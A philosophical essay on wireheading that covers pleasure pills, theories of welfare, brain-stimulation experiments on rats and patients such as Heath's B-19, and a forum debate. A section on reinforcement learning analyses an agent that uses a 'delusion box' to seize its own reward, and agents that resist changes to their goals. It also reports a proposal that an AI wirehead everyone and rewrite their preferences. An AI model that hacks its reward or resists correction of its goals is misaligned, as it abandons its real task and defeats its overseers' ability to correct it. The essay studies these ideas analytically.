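This last case shows that a real discovery and someone to enjoy it may not be enough. If a superior intelligence gave a physicist the correct theory, she might be delighted with it, but she wouldn't have worked it out herself. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky includes a person's own effort among the conditions for a race to be worth running. The other runners must be real, and the runner must have a real chance of losing, be conscious of it all, and use her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win".

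Yudkowsky imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games take effort, so programmers write software to help the players, until it seems simpler to make the games easy. In the end the player stares forever at a screen showing that she has won. He thinks people who still have to work would not actually want eternal ease, even though it sounds like good news to them. For the long run, he recommends goals that are good to pursue as well as to satisfy.

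The result sometimes matters more than the effort. Yudkowsky imagines someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, gaining skills and friends along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers her the cure for thirty dollars. She should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have had solving the problem. The discovery pill, by contrast, contains no cure, so someone who takes it instead of doing research may leave other people worse off. To judge whether the pill is better for her than research, we have to suppose that the same discoveries reach the world either way.

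One commenter on *High Challenge* saw no difference between valuing a process and valuing its end state, because the end state includes memories of the process. But memories can be false, so two people could have identical memories of solving a problem that only one of them solved, and Yudkowsky would value their histories differently. Another commenter objected that nobody designs her own brain, so thinking hard is no more one's own achievement than running on inherited muscles. Yudkowsky replied that he had only called some contests purer than others. On that view, effort can be more or less one's own, and a pill that helped a researcher concentrate would be quite different from one that gave her the joy of having finished.

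### Whether refusing the pill is better for Yudkowsky

In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky writes about what he values, what he would voluntarily take and where he is trying to steer the future. He never claims that the pill would leave him worse off, and his values don't imply that it would, since a person can value something that leaves her worse off, like the woman who gives her brother a kidney. He lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among his terminal values, and says that becoming a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential. In *High Challenge*, he rejects a life of passive experience because he would not prefer it and does not want to become "a happy blob".

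Toby, a commenter on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, distinguished two meanings of hedonism. He rejects psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own happiness, but accepts hedonism as a theory of welfare. He says Yudkowsky could therefore fight to avoid the pill and still have a better life if someone slipped it into his drink. This is coherent, so refusing the pill does not refute hedonism about welfare. Toby also says Yudkowsky should take the pill because it would make his life go better. That conclusion needs the further premise that people should always do what is best for themselves, which many people who accept hedonism about welfare would reject.

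Under hedonism, taking the pill is better for Yudkowsky only if it brings him more pleasure over his whole life. Stock predicts that it will, and Yudkowsky allows that Stock may be right. But under Parfit's Preference-Hedonism, a pleasure is an experience that someone wants while having it. Yudkowsky would know that his joy came from a pill. The feeling would count as a pleasure if he still wanted it to continue, whatever he had said beforehand, but not if this knowledge made him hate it and want it to stop.

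On desire theory, whether the pill is bad for Yudkowsky depends largely on how he uses it. It doesn't fulfil his desire to make discoveries, but it need not frustrate that desire either. If he worked in a laboratory all day and took the pill in the evening, the only thing he wanted and would lose is a life without the pill. He would lose much more if the pill replaced his research, as Stock expects. A desire theorist must also decide which of Yudkowsky's desires count. On Parfit's Success Theory, only desires about his own life do, so his wish to make discoveries himself would count, but his wish that humanity should fulfil its potential would not. Much of what he says against the pill would then be irrelevant to his welfare.

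An objective list theorist would have to claim that discovery or knowledge is good for Yudkowsky whether or not he wants it, and then weigh it against the extra pleasure, which probably belongs on the list too. His remarks about art and science fit best with a hybrid theory, on which people benefit from enjoying things that are worth enjoying. On that theory, joy without a discovery would do him little good. But Yudkowsky presents his two components as things he values, while a hybrid theorist makes a claim about what is good for anyone. Nozick also made a general claim in 1989, when he wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it.

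Toby gives three reasons for thinking that only happiness benefits people. The first is that almost everything we want for ourselves makes us happier, and we usually find that we would not want it without the happiness. This shows that happiness is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Yudkowsky agrees that a discovery nobody enjoys lacks full value. To decide between Toby and Yudkowsky, we also have to remove the discovery and keep the joy, as the pill does.

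Toby's second reason is that nothing can make our lives better without affecting our minds, but people who say that Nozick's deceived artist has a poor life deny this. His third is that desire theories count too many desires. He and his wife each want the other's life to go well, so each of them might count twice, and a person may want a Ferrari only because she wrongly thinks it is safe. He suspects that once we exclude all the unsuitable desires, we will be left with hedonism. However, we can exclude desires about other people's lives and desires based on mistakes without excluding a well-informed person's desire to discover something herself.

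### Objections to valuing discovery for its own sake

One commenter on the essay complained that Yudkowsky seems to "arbitrarily stop the chain of reasoning". He argued that if Yudkowsky values science and somebody else doesn't, there must be a reason, presumably that valuing science makes Yudkowsky happy. But every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. A hedonist stops at pleasure, and we could ask her why she values that. The commenter partly conceded this by suggesting that "happiness" may be our name for the final reason, whatever it is. In that case it is trivially true that everyone pursues happiness, and Yudkowsky's happiness includes making real discoveries, which the pill doesn't provide.

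A case from the same discussion shows why we need separate words for happiness and value. In one situation, your friend dies. In the other, your friend lives, but someone alters your brain so that you believe your friend is dead. You feel the same grief in both, yet you can prefer the second. A commenter put this case to someone who had treated "makes me happier" and "I value it more" as equivalent. After further argument, that person gave up the equivalence. He accepted that something can make the world better by his standards without affecting him, but can't make him happier without affecting him.

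Another LessWrong commenter compared Yudkowsky to a woman with a horrible disease who refuses antibiotics and dies because she wants to keep her body natural. The commenter argued that she has turned a preference into a terminal value, and that he has done the same with science. Defenders replied that the woman is probably confused. If she knew more chemistry and physics, she would see that "natural" does not mark the distinction she cares about, and she might take the drug. Yudkowsky, by contrast, knows what a discovery is and what the pill does, and no obvious fact would change his mind. One defender also cited *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) for neuroscientific evidence that people want things other than pleasure.

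This answers the charge of confusion, but the comparison also raises a problem about welfare. Suppose the woman understands all the chemistry and still refuses. Most of us would think she was making a terrible mistake about her own good, even if we respected her decision. If that judgment is right, something an informed person values for its own sake may still not be good for her. Yudkowsky's case is less extreme, because he loses some fun, while she loses her life and everything else she cares about. A desire theorist can say that her refusal is bad for her because it frustrates many of her other desires. But if she had no other desires, the theorist would have to approve of her choice.

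Cooijmans (2014), in *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, defends hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He agrees that people act for many reasons, but denies that everything that motivates them is valuable. He can spend hours clicking aimlessly around Facebook, which brings him more misery than pleasure, and he feels no need to call any part of it a terminal value. He adds that if terminal values had to explain our behaviour, the best candidate would be spreading our genes.

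The Facebook example is a good objection to inferring values from behaviour alone, but it is less effective against Yudkowsky. People scroll compulsively in spite of what they value, whereas Yudkowsky thinks about the pill in advance, endorses his refusal and would presumably still endorse it the next day. Cooijmans needs to show that a considered attachment to science is also a mistake. His main argument is that he cannot conceive of anything that is valuable in itself but neither pleasant nor painful. He compares this to being unable to imagine two and two making three, though he says he would change his mind if he came across such a thing.

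Other people say they can conceive of it easily, so the comparison with arithmetic is doubtful. A hedonist might answer that pleasure is special because we feel its goodness directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a defence of this kind, which holds that someone enjoying a pleasure can't be wrong about its goodness, just as someone seeing red can't be wrong about how red looks to her. He raises the worry that pleasure may seem good without being good. Even if the defence succeeded, it would show only that pleasure is good, which Yudkowsky accepts, and not that pleasure is the only good.

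Cooijmans also argues that we should not be too attached to what we want. If vanilla ice cream is plentiful and chocolate is scarce, a person who could easily come to like vanilla has a reason to do so, because insisting on chocolate makes it harder for everyone to get what they want. He calls this effect a "preferential footprint". He thinks that if everyone reduced theirs, only pleasure and pain would still matter to us, because we can't help caring about them. But Yudkowsky already agrees that ice cream matters only because somebody eats it, and the dispute is about whether science also matters only because of the people who enjoy it. Cooijmans's argument also supports a pill that would remove Yudkowsky's desire to make discoveries, which Stock's pill would leave intact.

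### Why Stock and Yudkowsky surprised each other

*Goal-thinking vs desire-thinking* (2019), a LessWrong post, traces such disagreements to two ways of thinking about what one wants. People who think in terms of goals want to accomplish them, and fear anything that reduces their power to act or makes them falsely believe they have succeeded. Others think in terms of desires, which they want to extinguish like an itch, and it doesn't much matter to them whether they scratch it or make it go away. To them, a pill that quiets the longing for discovery would be as good as a discovery.

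The post rejects the simpler explanation that one side regards happiness as the only terminal value, because that wouldn't account for Buddhism or for people who think a rational person would choose suicide. But the simpler explanation seems to fit Stock better. In Yudkowsky's account, Stock said the pill would be more fun and didn't talk about getting rid of desires. The post treats the pursuit of pleasant experiences as a kind of goal-thinking, so Stock and Yudkowsky may both have been thinking about goals, though Yudkowsky's was partly outside his own experience and Stock's was not.

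Few people think in only one of these ways. Most of us would refuse a pill that made us want to kill people, because we might then kill them. But it sounds like a joke when someone says he is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates it. The post treats the two arguments as having the same form. A commenter replied that they differ in what the person cares about. He wants people to stay alive, and a murder pill would work against that outcome in the world. With food, he wants to enjoy his meals, so learning to like spinach would help. Stock seems to have assumed that scientists want discovery for the enjoyment, as this commenter wants food, while Yudkowsky's desire for it is more like the commenter's desire for people to live.

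The same commenter described happiness as an internal estimate of how well one's goals are going. Someone who pursues the estimate directly may raise it without getting closer to the goals, but he thought it reasonable to care about the feeling too. If a person has met half of her goals, he would rather she felt that she had met 60 per cent than 40. A researcher who agreed with him could take Stock's pill after a disappointing week in the laboratory and still refuse to take it as a substitute for doing research.

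## Stimulating reward directly in animals, patients and learning machines

Since the 1950s, researchers have used electrodes to stimulate reward directly in the brain, first in rats and then in people, though nobody has made the pill that Yudkowsky refused. Nozick and Yudkowsky could stipulate that the users in their thought experiments enjoy themselves, but an observer of a real electrode experiment sees only that the subject seeks more stimulation, and has to work out whether the subject enjoys it.

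### What the rats did

Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts how the discovery began by accident. James Olds and Peter Milner meant to stimulate part of the midbrain, but in the first rat that Olds operated on himself, the electrode ended up in the forebrain. Olds let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current whenever it reached a certain corner. The rat kept returning to that corner, and when he chose a different spot, it went there instead. The rat died before the tests were finished and nobody recovered its brain, so only an X-ray showed where the electrode had been.

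In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever to send a weak current into their own brains. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, the 15 rats had electrodes in different places. The experimenters recorded whether each rat responded at least once in every 30-second interval.

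| Electrode site | Rats | Time spent responding, current on | Time spent responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate area | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

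The septal area, deep in the forebrain, gave the clearest result. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, which suggests they disliked it. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the other figures are rough.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives the rats' hourly rates of pressing, which these percentages don't show. In a small box where pressing did nothing, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and then five times an hour or less. A rewarding current raised the rate to about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus and often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus. The highest rate, in part of the tegmentum, was 7,000 an hour, or almost two presses a second. Each shock lasted half a second at most, so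 the rat had to let go and press again to get another.

Other psychologists suspected that the current merely excited the rats, or left an itch that only more current could relieve. Olds therefore trained hungry rats to run through a maze for the current. Each day's first run took them over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. From the second day on, they began that run a day after last receiving the current, so no itch could have been driving them. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Some endured at least twice as much pain for the current as hungry rats did for food, and in a later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds put the figure at four times. That article also describes rats that could eat for only 45 minutes a day. When Olds offered them the current as well, they almost stopped eating,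 and they would have starved if he had not intervened.

Whether a rat became sated depended on where its electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed its lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had the lever for 24 hours. The familiar picture of an animal that presses until it collapses fits only the first rat.

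### What patients felt and whether they kept pressing

The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, many of them from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He was especially interested in the septal area. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression, who was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 pressed his septal button 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds. On other occasions he pressed it 1,500 and 900 times. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested each time Heath's team took the device away.

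Heath was also trying to change what B-19 wanted. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe using the pleasure and confidence that the current produced to start heterosexual arousal. The electrode was therefore meant to work partly as Arneson's pill does, by giving him new desires. Heath claimed that the change lasted, but a later review casts doubt on this, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

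Other patients' reports are harder to interpret. Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, describes a man with narcolepsy who for seventeen weeks carried a stimulator that counted his presses. He used the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a reason to press it apart from how it felt. He may be one of the two patients in Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), which concludes that patients will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. Heath later told the journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi that people, unlike Olds's rats, did not stimulate themselves constantly when they already felt good, and that the current had a large effect only when they were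 depressed.

Delgado also summarises a series of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, in whom surgeons had placed 643 contacts. At 360 contacts, the current made patients relaxed, comfortable or a little sleepy. At 39, it brought a good mood or euphoria, and patients sometimes wanted more. At about 200, it caused anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions. At three points, patients enjoyed the current, felt completely satisfied and wanted no more for a while. Counting only how often these patients asked for current would underestimate how much they had enjoyed it.

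Stimulating the septal area did not reliably produce bliss. Heath reported in 1964 that it had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but had never produced an orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* recounts this result and notes that researchers disagree about whether the stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more. The evidence on pain is also mixed. In HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, Heath says that septal stimulation turned off the pain of cancer and arthritis, but *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that only one of six patients in a 1967 study had satisfactory relief. In a later group, 12 of 19 had partial relief, and stronger currents brought a feeling of well-being. Another surgeon, however, found that septal stimulation caused flushing and nausea.

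Doctors now use deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends pulses to a chosen region, to treat tremor and, experimentally, depression and addiction. Neurologists usually adjust the current, so patients don't press a lever that would show how much they want it, but they can describe its effects. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, one man laughed during stimulation of his amygdala and said he "could do this all day". He also saw a green pasture and longed to be there, so he seems to have been enjoying himself while wanting something he didn't have. A second patient felt some euphoria and described himself as "practically normal".

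Stimulation can also weaken a desire. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, discuss a man whose doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, to treat anxiety. He remained anxious, but his dependence on alcohol largely went away. Koivuniemi and Otto argue that once doctors know of such an effect, they need the patient's consent to keep producing it, even if it is welcome. They contrast this case with a 1963 experiment in which Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button and kept changing which electrodes these controls activated. Heath's group did not state in the published report that he consented or understood why they were doing it.

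### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain much of this by distinguishing liking, the pleasure of getting a reward, from wanting, the pull that a reward or a cue for it has on behaviour. The two usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Researchers measure liking and wanting separately. *On the physiology of jouissance* explains that they judge liking from a rat's face and wanting from how hard it will work for a reward. A rat licks its lips at a taste it likes and gapes at one it dislikes. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) gives reasons to think these expressions track pleasure. Sweet tastes make hungry rats lick their lips more than full ones, just as food tastes better to hungry people. Very strong salt normally makes rats gape, but rats short of salt lick their lips instead, and people short of salt report enjoying it.

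Berridge and other researchers then changed rats' levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells and that many people still think of as the pleasure chemical. The rats' facial reactions to sugar did not change. The 2011 post cites similar evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone else. Treatments that block or deplete dopamine make people want amphetamine and cocaine less, but the drugs remain pleasant.

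Raising dopamine increases wanting but not liking. Mice with raised levels work harder for sweet food and are harder to distract, but show no more liking when they get it. When drugs raise dopamine in people, the increase correlates with how much they say they want more of the drug, but not with how much they say they like it.

Exciting dopamine neurons directly can also sustain lever-pressing. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, eight mice rarely pressed a lever that only turned on a light above it. When each press also sent pulses of light into the brain to excite these neurons, the mice pressed more and more over the next few sessions. Together with the taste experiments, this shows how an animal could work hard for a current that it doesn't much enjoy, although lever-pressing alone can't show whether these mice felt pleasure.

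Berridge adds an anatomical reason in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. A large and robust dopamine system produces wanting, whereas liking depends on a few small "hedonic hotspots" that are easily disrupted. He suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The evidence for hotspots comes mainly from rodents. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* lists many regions of the human brain whose activity reflects pleasure, but this activity does not necessarily cause the pleasure.

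"Pleasure centre" is a misleading name for what Olds found. Norgren explains that psychologists of the time treated reinforcement as another word for reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. But reinforcement means only that an animal repeats what it did. Olds also didn't find a single centre, since between a quarter and a third of the points he tested supported self-stimulation. Norgren also describes experiments by Warren Roberts in which animals pressed a pedal rapidly as long as they had to stay in the box, but quickly escaped if they could, which they would have had no reason to do if they were simply enjoying themselves.

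The rats may still have felt some pleasure. An electrode excites every kind of cell within about half a millimetre of its tip, so it could easily reach both systems. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs found that stimulation made cats purr at only three of more than 400 sites, all in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later recorded some of his fastest lever-pressing. Purring is only an indirect sign of pleasure, but it doesn't look like craving alone.

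### Whether people want more than pleasure

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses this research against two claims. One is that people do everything for the sake of pleasure, and the other is that a superintelligent machine would be safe if its makers programmed it to maximise pleasure. (Kaj Sotala had already used the distinction between wanting and liking in 2010 to defend people who refuse to be wireheaded.)

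The post begins with a version of Nozick's thought experiment. Scientists offer to connect you to a machine that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then to send you into deep space, where nobody can ever interfere. According to the post, most people refuse because they also want to visit Costa Rica, have good sex and help the people they love. One commenter thought the word "machine" made readers picture a morphine pump. Another replied that a machine offering maximal pleasure should be able to keep its user from feeling alone. One of the two also argued that pleasure without variety could not be maximal. The post accepts that people can misread their own desires, so it turns to neuroscience for confirmation.

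The neuroscience does count against the simple theory that wanting something is just remembering that it was pleasant. Researchers gave rats very strong salt the first time their bodies were short of salt. The rats had never enjoyed salt that strong, but their brains immediately showed the signs of wanting it. So animals can want something without having learned from experience that it is pleasant.

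But the post's conclusion is broader than that, and the inference to it is weaker, because what causes a desire is not the same as what the desire is for. A gambler may play for a thrill he expects and then feel nothing when he wins. This is wanting without liking, but the thrill was still what he wanted. Refuting the claim that people pursue only pleasure requires showing that they aim at something else, and a failure to enjoy what they get doesn't show that.

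One commenter, objecting from the other direction, thought it more plausible that people who say they want travel or friendship really want "a dopamine hit", and that a proper wireheading machine would stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. This is the same mistake. Dopamine may help cause a woman's desire for her sister to recover from an illness, but it doesn't follow that she wants dopamine. She wants her sister to be well, and would not accept a dopamine injection instead.

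The word "wanting" is also ambiguous. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes a passage explaining that neuroscientists put the word in quotation marks because their "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes it from cognitive desire, which has an object that a person can state. The post's experiments concern "wanting" in the neuroscientists' sense, but a wish to help one's family is a cognitive desire. The post's best evidence that people want more than pleasure is therefore that they refuse the machine and can say why. The neuroscience shows that wanting more than pleasure is possible, by removing one reason to think that every desire must be for pleasure.

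### An agent with a delusion box

Computer scientists have described the same shortcut for artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after it acts, and learns to act in ways that increase it. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving such an agent a "delusion box" that lets it control what it observes, including the reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to the 1954 experiment, because in both cases an action raises the reward without achieving anything else.

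Suppose two agents each have ten steps left in a job sorting parcels. Each step of sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and each step in the box shows a reward of 1. The first agent adds up the rewards it expects to see. The second predicts what will happen to the parcels and scores that outcome by its present goal, under which each step of real sorting is worth 0.6.

| Plan for ten steps | Total signal the agent would see | Outcome scored by its present goal |
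|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Enter the box | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

The agent that maximises the signal enters the box, and would do so even if getting in took three steps without reward, since 7 is still more than 6. The agent that scores the outcome keeps sorting. It can predict that the box would show it a reward of 1, but its goal does not depend on that number.

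Hibbard recommends the second design, which he calls a model-based utility function because the agent assigns value to states of the world as its model represents them. He supports it by explaining why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. He foresees that the drug would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. Since he cares about these things now, he counts that change as bad, however content he might be afterwards.

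The addiction case goes further than the delusion box because the drug changes the goal itself. Suppose a device could rewrite the parcel-sorter's goal so that each idle step was worth 1. If the agent scored the next ten steps by the goal it would have afterwards, idleness would be worth 10 and it would use the device. If it scored them by its present goal, idleness would be worth nothing. The essayist Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, draws the same distinction between agents that evaluate a change after making it and agents that evaluate it beforehand. An agent that evaluates changes beforehand would also guard against changing its goals by accident. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of real programs that wireheaded themselves.

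Hibbard's design works only if the agent's model is accurate, though he points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters too. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. Hibbard's own example of methamphetamine also suggests a difficulty, because people who know what the drug will do to their marriages still become addicted to it. If Berridge and Robinson are right, a craving can move someone to act against the goals by which he would judge the result. Scoring a change by present goals also protects bad goals as well as good ones. An agent that wanted only to count blades of grass would refuse a change that led it to care about anything else.

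Not every agent that people train with reward belongs in the first column of the table. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, but the finished agent need not have reward as its goal. If the parcel-sorter never came across the box in training, it has received no reward for entering it and may have learned only to sort parcels. Tomasik makes a similar point about evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring about happiness, justice and art. He thinks simple learners would wirehead only by accident, like a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a bulb. Olds's rats also found the current by accident, when they stepped on a pedal while looking out of their box. Ring and Orseau's result applies to an agent that aims at reward and can work out what the parcel-sorter's box does.

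### Whether the stimulated subject is better off

None of this evidence settles whether stimulation is good for the subject. For a hedonist, that depends on how the current feels, which we can't learn from the rate of pressing. B-19 said he felt pleasure, and if we believe him, his sessions were good for him while they lasted. The man with narcolepsy felt good and frustrated at the same time, so a hedonist would have to weigh one feeling against the other. If a rat craved the current without enjoying it, the pressing did it no good.

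A desire theorist has to decide whether a craving counts as a desire. If it does, a rat that presses 5,000 times an hour satisfies a desire with each press, and could be doing very well even as it starves. If only cognitive desires count, we may learn nothing about the rat's welfare from its pressing, and we would have to ask what else B-19 wanted from his life. An objective list theorist would look at what the stimulation displaced, such as food for the rats, or friends and work for a person who never put the button down.

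The parcel-sorter example shows even less about welfare. An agent refuses the box because the box scores low on its present goal, whether or not the agent can feel anything or be benefited or harmed. Hibbard's rule also covers how to choose before a change, not whose verdict is correct afterwards. B-19 protested when the researchers came to take away his button, which might show that he had discovered something good, or only that the current had made him want more of it.

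## Whether a wireheaded person's approval shows that refusing was a mistake

B-19 wanted to keep his button once he had used it. If most people would feel the same after trying such a device, perhaps those who refuse it now are wrong about what they want. The suggestion came up on LessWrong in January 2010, in a thread about what a powerful AI should do for people if it had been successfully built to serve human interests. A poster called denisbider argued that it should wirehead everyone. People enjoy exploring and creating things, but an AI that could rewire brains could supply the enjoyment without the activity, and direct stimulation would be the most efficient way to do it. If anyone objected, the AI could change their preferences so that they wanted permanent bliss.

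Wei Dai, another forum member, made a more careful suggestion. People who say they don't want wireheading have never tried it, and the AI might find that they would want it if they knew how it felt. One participant answered that he already accepted that the experience would be as good as possible, and that he still wanted to go on thinking and doing things, even if he would be less happy. Wei Dai replied that the participant didn't know how good the experience would be. He said that someone who had never felt much pain might, in the same way, mistakenly agree to a year of torture in exchange for a year of thinking and doing things.

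Sotala replied the next day in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010). He first took Wei Dai to be saying that our wireheaded selves would probably prefer to stay wireheaded, an argument he had often heard and had used himself. He added a correction when Wei Dai asked for one. Wei Dai was asking about an unchanged person who has learned something, whereas a wireheaded self is someone whose brain the device has already changed. Most of Sotala's post answers the argument about wireheaded selves.

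### Approval as part of the design

Sotala starts by distinguishing wanting from liking. Good food and sex feel very good, but people don't immediately crave more of them, because they get full or tired. So intense pleasure doesn't guarantee that a person will want it to continue. An engineer could wirehead someone so that she wanted nothing else, or so that she didn't care whether it went on. The engineer could even make her enjoy every minute and still want it to stop, just as someone can enjoy a party and want to leave.

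Whether the user approves afterwards therefore depends on which device the engineer builds. Sotala concludes that "Am I mistaken about wanting to be wireheaded?" is the wrong question, because the answer depends on how we define wireheading. If the definition includes a change that makes people want the current, they will of course want it afterwards, and we can't infer from this whether they were wrong before.

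One commenter objected that people get tired and full only because of their present bodies, which future technology could alter. Sotala agreed that we could upgrade ourselves to want sex and food all the time, but replied that we could equally upgrade ourselves so that pleasure and wanting had nothing to do with each other. His reply is enough for his purpose, although some kinds of approval would be better evidence than others that refusing was a mistake. Suppose a device raised only the user's pleasure, left her motives alone, and could be switched off for a month while she thought it over. If she then asked to have it back, we couldn't dismiss her request as the result of a desire the engineer had installed.

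### The anti-wirehead

Sotala's next case is meant for readers who still think that later approval counts. Surgeons rewire a man so that he feels excruciating pain and seeks to stay in it. If the pain stops, he compulsively tries to get it back. Sotala calls this "anti-wireheading" and asks whether it would be all right to do it to someone on the grounds that he would afterwards realise he had been mistaken about not wanting it. Sotala expects readers to say no.

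| Person | How the condition feels | Does the person want it to go on? | What the person's later wants would imply about refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirehead who craves the current | Wonderful | Yes | Refusing was a mistake |
| Indifferent wirehead | Wonderful | Doesn't care | Nothing |
| Reluctant wirehead | Wonderful | No | Refusing was right |
| Anti-wirehead | Agonising | Yes | Refusing was a mistake |

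The last column applies the rule that Sotala attacks. Under that rule, three people who feel exactly the same get three different verdicts, and the anti-wirehead gets the same verdict as the happiest user.

The case may be incoherent, however. On Parfit's account, pains are experiences a person wants to be rid of, so it seems that nobody could be in pain and want to stay in it. There is no contradiction if the surgeons install only a craving, so that the man hates the pain and wishes it would end but keeps going back to the switch. But then he still thinks he was right to refuse, so he isn't a counterexample to a rule about people who are glad afterwards.

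Suppose instead that the surgeons make him stop minding the sensation altogether. Like people who take the painkilling drugs that Heathwood discusses, he would no longer be in pain on Parfit's definition, and it isn't obvious that he would be badly off. We may recoil only because we imagine the sensation together with our own dislike of it.

The case works best if the anti-wirehead dislikes the sensation as much as ever but sincerely prefers the whole condition to any other. Freud refused painkillers because he wanted to think, which shows that something like this is possible. The anti-wirehead has no such reason, only a preference that the surgeons gave him. But a Preference-Hedonist would apparently have to treat the two cases alike and count the agony as better for the anti-wirehead, which seems a good objection to Preference-Hedonism.

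If Sotala's case is coherent, it shows that someone can approve of a change that was terrible for him. It doesn't show that wireheading is terrible, because the wirehead feels wonderful. A hedonist who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels can say that wireheading is good for people, that anti-wireheading is bad for them, and that their approval is irrelevant to both. One participant in the original thread defended this view with nearly the same example, arguing that agony would not become valuable just because someone's brain made him value it. Sotala's case is therefore an objection only to arguments for wireheading that rely on the user's approval.

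Sotala also asks whether anti-wireheading somebody would be "okay", which involves the wrong of operating on a man against his will. But if the rewiring happened by accident, most of us would still be very sorry for the man, so our reaction is also a judgement about his welfare.

### Sushi, beef and ice cream

Sotala thinks it doesn't make sense for someone to say "I thought I wouldn't want this, but I tried it and realised I was wrong". The experience altered the person's brain and so changed what she wanted, but that doesn't make her earlier want an error. He adds that people can certainly be mistaken about whether they will like something.

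One commenter thought this went too far. Suppose a woman doesn't want to try sushi, but a friend persuades her and she eats it constantly from then on. We would naturally say that she was mistaken about sushi, though her story has the same form as that of a man who doesn't want wireheading, gives in to a friend and never wants to stop. The commenter then described a committed vegetarian whom others force to eat beef. He likes it so much that he can't resist it afterwards, though eating it causes him great distress. We would say that he was right not to want beef. The commenter thought the cases differ because only pleasure is at stake for the woman, while the vegetarian also has a value that the pleasure overrides.

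Another commenter offered a simpler explanation. The woman wrongly predicted that she would say "Yuck!", whereas someone who refuses wireheading correctly predicts that he would enjoy it immensely. This explanation also covers the vegetarian, who may have known that beef tastes good. It preserves most of Sotala's point, because on this explanation the ordinary remark about sushi is about wrongly predicting whether one would like it.

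Wei Dai would not accept that the refuser's prediction is accurate, since a person can know that an experience will be the best possible and still greatly underestimate how good it will be. He asked Sotala to imagine two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream, one red and one blue. You choose the red one because you like red and know nothing else about either flavour. An AI then tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted, so surely you would switch.

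Sotala agreed that he would switch to the blue ice cream if an AI told him it tasted better, but only because he had wanted the better taste all along and now knew how to get it. He compared this to learning that people choosing a home underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the effect of extra space. Someone who wants to be happy may then pick a different house without changing what she ultimately wants. But if he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the AI's news would have given him no reason to switch. Sotala thinks many people who refuse wireheading have a preference of this kind. They want the best life they can have, provided the enjoyment doesn't come from wireheading.

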